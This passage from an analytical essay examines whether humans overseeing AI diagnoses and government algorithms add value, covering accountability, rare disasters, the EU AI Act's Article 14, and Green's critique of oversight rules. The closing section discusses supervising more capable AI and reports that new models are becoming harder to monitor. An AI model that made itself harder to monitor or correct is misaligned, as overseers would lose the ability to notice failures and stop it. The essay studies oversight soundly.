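The cockpit also shows what is wrong with Singh's signature. Before landing, each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they are set and cross-checked. If a pilot said so without looking, a recording would sound the same, but the cockpit would have lost a safeguard. Singh's hospital has lost a safeguard in the same way, even though its records show a doctor's approval.

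Hutchins based his account on manuals and more than 100 flights as an observer. He explains how the procedure works but doesn't compare its accuracy with another's. The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because a speed card has the same numbers on every flight, whereas an AI can be wrong about a new patient in a way nobody has seen before. Even if we treat memory as a property of the whole cockpit, we still want to know which pilot picked the wrong card.

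Hardwig reaches a similar puzzle about knowledge. He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team got a particular number. Either a person can know something without having the evidence, or no single author knows the result and only the group does. The second option lets us keep the idea that whoever knows something also understands it, and it fits Cho and Lopez well enough. But when Singh signs, nobody at the hospital has connected the man's symptoms, and it is doubtful whether "we know" is true if only the AI has connected them.

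### Trusting the process

The patient wants to know whether to accept the diagnosis, and may not care where the reasoning took place. Ferrario and colleagues offer an answer that doesn't require anyone to have reasons of Hardwig's kind. They use computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives good results for that task. They treat the doctor and the AI, working to a fixed procedure, as one such process.

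Past synergy is one sign that the process is reliable, because it suggests that the person or the AI alone would have done worse. Other signs are that the method meets medical standards of evidence, and that the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and retests the system after updates.

A process can be reliable without synergy. No team could beat an AI that never made a mistake, but a doctor who always accepted its answers would be part of a very reliable process. Singh's patient could therefore be justified in accepting the diagnosis, provided someone has established that the AI is reliable for cases like his and keeps checking that it still is. Singh isn't doing that checking, so the patient depends on someone else to do it.

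Cho can't use a record of synergy to decide whether to overrule the AI today, because it covers only past cases, but it can support a decision to follow the procedure. More detailed records can be more useful for an individual case if they group past patients by something a doctor can see at the time, such as whether she agrees with the AI. In the invented figures, the AI is right 96% of the time when Cho agrees with it and 76% of the time when she doesn't. If she ordered a definitive test whenever they disagreed, 974 of the 1,000 patients would get the right diagnosis.

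Ferrario and colleagues also want hospitals to count the cost. They propose measuring the net gain as

$$\Delta - \lambda c$$

Here $\Delta$ is the better member's loss minus the team's loss, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the improvement the hospital requires per unit of cost. If Cho's check takes five minutes per patient, she needs 83 hours for 1,000 patients. With the tests, she prevents 74 errors, so each prevented error takes a little over an hour of her time and about four tests. A hospital might well consider that worthwhile for missed cancers but not for missed colds.

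They acknowledge a worry that their theory doesn't settle who deserves credit for a result. They reply that hospitals should publish a checklist of evidence about the process. The checklist would help a patient decide whether to trust the diagnosis, but it wouldn't show whether Singh, Cho or Lopez had earned any credit for it.

### Taking the doctor away

Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of an extended system makes it less competent, as removing part of the brain would. The AI-alone arm of a trial similarly removes the doctor. Comparing it with the arm where she works with the AI measures how much she changes accuracy, which is easy to confuse with how much credit she deserves.

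None of the three doctors made any difference to the diagnosis of the man with Addison's disease, because the AI would have gotten it right without them. But Cho also reached the right diagnosis without the AI. When two people solve a problem independently, both have solved it, even though either one's answer would have been enough.

The two ideas also differ when applied to many patients. Suppose Cho disagrees with the AI and keeps her own answer for 200 of the 308 patients, and is right about 60 of them and wrong about 140. Suppose Lopez finds the right disease further down the AI's ranking for 40 patients, but rejects the AI's correct first choice for another 40.

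| Who makes the diagnosis | Right out of 1,000 | Difference from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | – |
| Singh, who signs everything | 900 | 0 |
| Lopez, who reasons from the list | 900 | 0 |
| Cho, who often keeps her own answer | 820 | −80 |
| Cho, who orders a test when they disagree | 974 | +74 |

Singh and Lopez make the same difference, although Lopez thought about all of these patients and Singh thought about none of them. Cho is equally skilled in both of her rows, so the difference she makes depends on what the hospital asks her to do when she disagrees with the AI. In the row where she often keeps her own answer, her patients would on average be better off without her. She still deserves credit for working out that the man had Addison's disease.

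She is also responsible for the 140 patients whose correct diagnosis she replaced with a wrong one, because she had the authority to make those decisions. How much we should blame her depends on what she could have known. If the hospital never told her how her disagreements with the AI turned out, she had little chance to learn that she was usually wrong, and much of the blame belongs to the people who set up the system.

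Singh's case is different because his involvement changes nothing even when the AI is wrong. The woman with the failing pituitary gland would have had the same wrong diagnosis without him. If responsibility required making a difference, he could never be responsible for anything he signed, even though the hospital employed him to read the answers and, by signing, he assured the woman that a doctor had read them. Legal liability aside, the fair comparison is with what would have happened if he had done his job. If the hospital gives him 200 answers to sign in an hour, he can't do that job, and whoever set the workload shares the blame.

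## Does the case for human oversight depend on the claim?

Dr Singh signs the AI's answers without reading them. His hospital could give him time to read them, or it could stop asking him to sign. If he is there only to make the diagnoses more accurate, the hospital should choose whichever arrangement leads to fewer mistakes, which may be the AI alone. But hospitals, courts and welfare offices also keep people involved for other reasons, most of which don't require humans and AI together to outperform AI alone.

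| Reason to keep a person involved | Must the team beat the AI? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors on average | Yes, on accuracy | Nothing more |
| Fewer disasters | Yes, on the total harm from errors | Evidence about rare, severe errors |
| Someone answers for the decision | No | She has real control over it |
| The people affected want it | No | She really considers their case |
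| Someone can correct or stop the system | No | She can notice a failure in time, and has something safe to fall back on |

The argument that human oversight improves accuracy depends on the claim. In the pooled experiments, teams usually did worse than the AI when the AI was the stronger partner, so anyone who makes this argument needs a trial from their own field that compares the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Even a trial in which the team does best may not settle the matter because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, a better average can hide higher error rates for one group of patients, and a team can beat both its members while making it harder to hold anyone accountable.

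### Rare disasters

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases to diagnose. An ordinary error, such as an unnecessary follow-up appointment, does 1 unit of harm. A disaster, such as sending home a patient with a brain haemorrhage, does 100. The AI alone makes 50 errors, including 5 disasters, and the team makes 60, including 2 disasters.

$$\text{AI alone: } 45 \times 1 + 5 \times 100 = 545$$

$$\text{Team: } 58 \times 1 + 2 \times 100 = 258$$

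The team is less accurate than the AI (94% against 95%), but its errors do less than half as much harm. The team's advantage doesn't depend much on the figure of 100, because it does less harm than the AI whenever a disaster is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an ordinary error.

The case for human oversight does depend on the person preventing more disasters than she causes. If she causes more than she prevents, it becomes a case against oversight, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

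| Assumption | Who decides | Ordinary errors | Disasters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person prevents disasters | AI alone | 45 | 5 | 545 |
| | Team | 58 | 2 | 258 |
| The person causes disasters | AI alone | 48 | 2 | 248 |
| | Team | 55 | 5 | 555 |

The second assumption is plausible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The automatic safety system started extra pumps. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

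Few studies can show which assumption is right for a given job. If the true rates were 5 and 2 disasters per 1,000 cases, a trial would need roughly 6,000 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI-alone arms in the two American diagnosis trials with GPT-4 had 18 and 30 answers. At 5 disasters per 1,000, there is an 86% chance that 30 answers would include no disasters. The Swedish and German screening studies were much larger, but neither had an AI-alone arm.

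Researchers could fill a smaller trial with dangerous cases, but people may be more alert when danger is common than when it is rare. The argument from disasters may well be right in some hospitals, but it now rests mostly on a guess.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient can ask a doctor to explain her decisions, and a court or a medical board can punish the doctor, even if she doesn't make the AI more accurate. The World Medical Association wants a physician to review every AI output mainly because physicians can be held accountable in this way. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way, but she is concerned that the blame often falls on the wrong person.

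Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming her protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed the operators the level of cooling water directly, and managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks. But less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

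Her most recent case is from March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may have been watching a video, so she wasn't blameless. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge warned about.

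Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than how courts assign liability. She also gives a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that slow, careful inquiries can protect operators from unfair blame.

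Taking the operator away wouldn't necessarily shift the blame to the maker, either. In its reports, Google mostly blamed other drivers for accidents involving its self-driving test cars. Elish suggests the cars may have contributed to some of these accidents by driving in ways that other people didn't expect.

A person can therefore be accountable for an AI's decisions even if the two together do no better than the AI alone, but only if she can overrule it. A hospital that wants a doctor to answer for an AI's diagnosis has to give her the time, information and authority to reject it, or she will be blamed for errors she couldn't have prevented.

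### What the people affected want

Some people simply want a human to decide. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which people found algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than people's, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. European data protection law partly recognises this wish by giving people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

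This reason doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone whose benefits are at stake may want an official to listen to her circumstances even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Green also reports a philosophical argument for this view, that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment whenever a decision depends on ethics and context.

Respecting the wish can lead to more mistakes, though. In the invented example, the AI alone is right in 90% of cases and the doctor using it in 82%, so 1,000 patients who choose the doctor would receive 80 more wrong diagnoses. A patient who is told about that risk can reasonably accept it for himself. The risk is harder to justify when the mistakes harm someone else, such as a child whom a social worker fails to protect. Other patients may prefer the more accurate AI, so this argument supports giving people a choice more than requiring that a human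 always decide. Green himself notes that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

### Correcting or stopping the system

A person who is worse than an AI at every case can still be useful as the one who decides when to shut it off. Suppose an AI starts labelling almost every mammogram normal after an update. A manager who can't read a mammogram could see that the number of women recalled for tests has fallen from 37 per 1,000 to 5, and suspend the system. To do this, she needs figures that reveal the failure and the authority to act on them. Likewise, the researchers who reset the threshold of Google's breast-screening AI at British sites didn't need to outperform it on individual scans.

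Stopping a system is only safe if there is something to fall back on. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Elish adds that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this plane.

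She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. But the crash shows that a right to take over is little use to people who lack practice or can't tell what is happening. A hospital that wants to be able to switch off its AI has to keep enough staff who can work without it.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including credit scoring, software for sorting job applications, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

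Article 14 of the Act sets the rules for oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
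- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, although a false match could do great harm there.

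Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article doesn't require the person and the AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone, so it fits the arguments about preventing disasters and being able to stop a system better than the argument about average accuracy. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system operates, so the article doesn't require a person to check every output.

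Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law that, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July. According to the EU diplomatic service's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the high-risk rules, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendment also exempts machinery from the direct application of the Act, and it allows the EU to limit the Act's requirements where the law on a product, such as a medical device, already has similar ones. A hospital's diagnostic AI may therefore face somewhat different rules from a bank's credit software.

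### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the evidence is against this assumption.

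For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but often to detain people the algorithm would release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that oversight is working. Green replies that if an algorithm needs that many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

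His second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because scores that may not change any sentences can't improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use them.

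Having a human involved can also shield the people who chose the system from blame, much as Elish describes. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and the technology companies blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had decided to use it.

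There are good replies to Green. People sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a program that scores the risk to children, and clinicians beat both the AI and their own unaided scores in three of the seven studies that recorded each changed answer. Better procedures may also help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green accepts both points and calls the potential for improvement an open question. But he doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem, partly because of Bainbridge's argument about checking a better machine. The evidence supports the conclusion that agencies should test whether people can oversee an algorithm instead of assuming it, but not the stronger conclusion that people can't.

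A more serious reply is that Green mostly judges oversight by whether people correct individual decisions well. An official who hears appeals, or who can suspend a whole program, may be worth having even if most overrides by front-line staff are mistakes. This is a strong defence of oversight in general, but it does little to justify asking a clerk to approve hundreds of outputs a day. Green's own proposal is close to this view. He doesn't want to leave algorithms to run by themselves. Before an agency could use a system, he would make it justify the system in writing, provide evidence that people can do the oversight it plans, and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body, such as a city council.

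His test for combining people with an algorithm is whether the algorithm improves human decisions. This measures augmentation rather than synergy, so a team could pass even if the algorithm alone would be more accurate. The test makes sense for decisions that he thinks need human discretion, because he has already ruled out leaving those to the algorithm. When little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let it make most or all of the decisions, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

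Governments have moved only part of the way towards his proposal. In American policy on government AI, keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). In Europe, from December 2027, some organisations will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to a regulator (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This duty resembles the written justification Green proposes, but it doesn't include the democratic approval.

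### Supervising a more capable system

All these arguments become harder to apply as AI improves. A supervisor who knows less than the system may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the system's remaining mistakes may be in the cases she understands least. Researchers call the search for solutions scalable oversight, and *Toward Human AI Complementarity* notes that tests of the proposed methods are still limited. Supervision by a second AI is easier to scale up, but that AI may have the same blind spots as the first. People also have to judge whether the system is doing what they want, which is partly a question about their own values.

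The European Commission is already concerned about this. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

A person doesn't have to be better than an AI at its job to stop it, but she does have to recognise when something has gone wrong. The manager in the mammogram example could do this because the failure showed up in a simple count of recalls. If an AI's work is too complex for any such count, or if its mistakes look just like its successes, the person overseeing it may still have the legal right to switch it off but never know when to do so.
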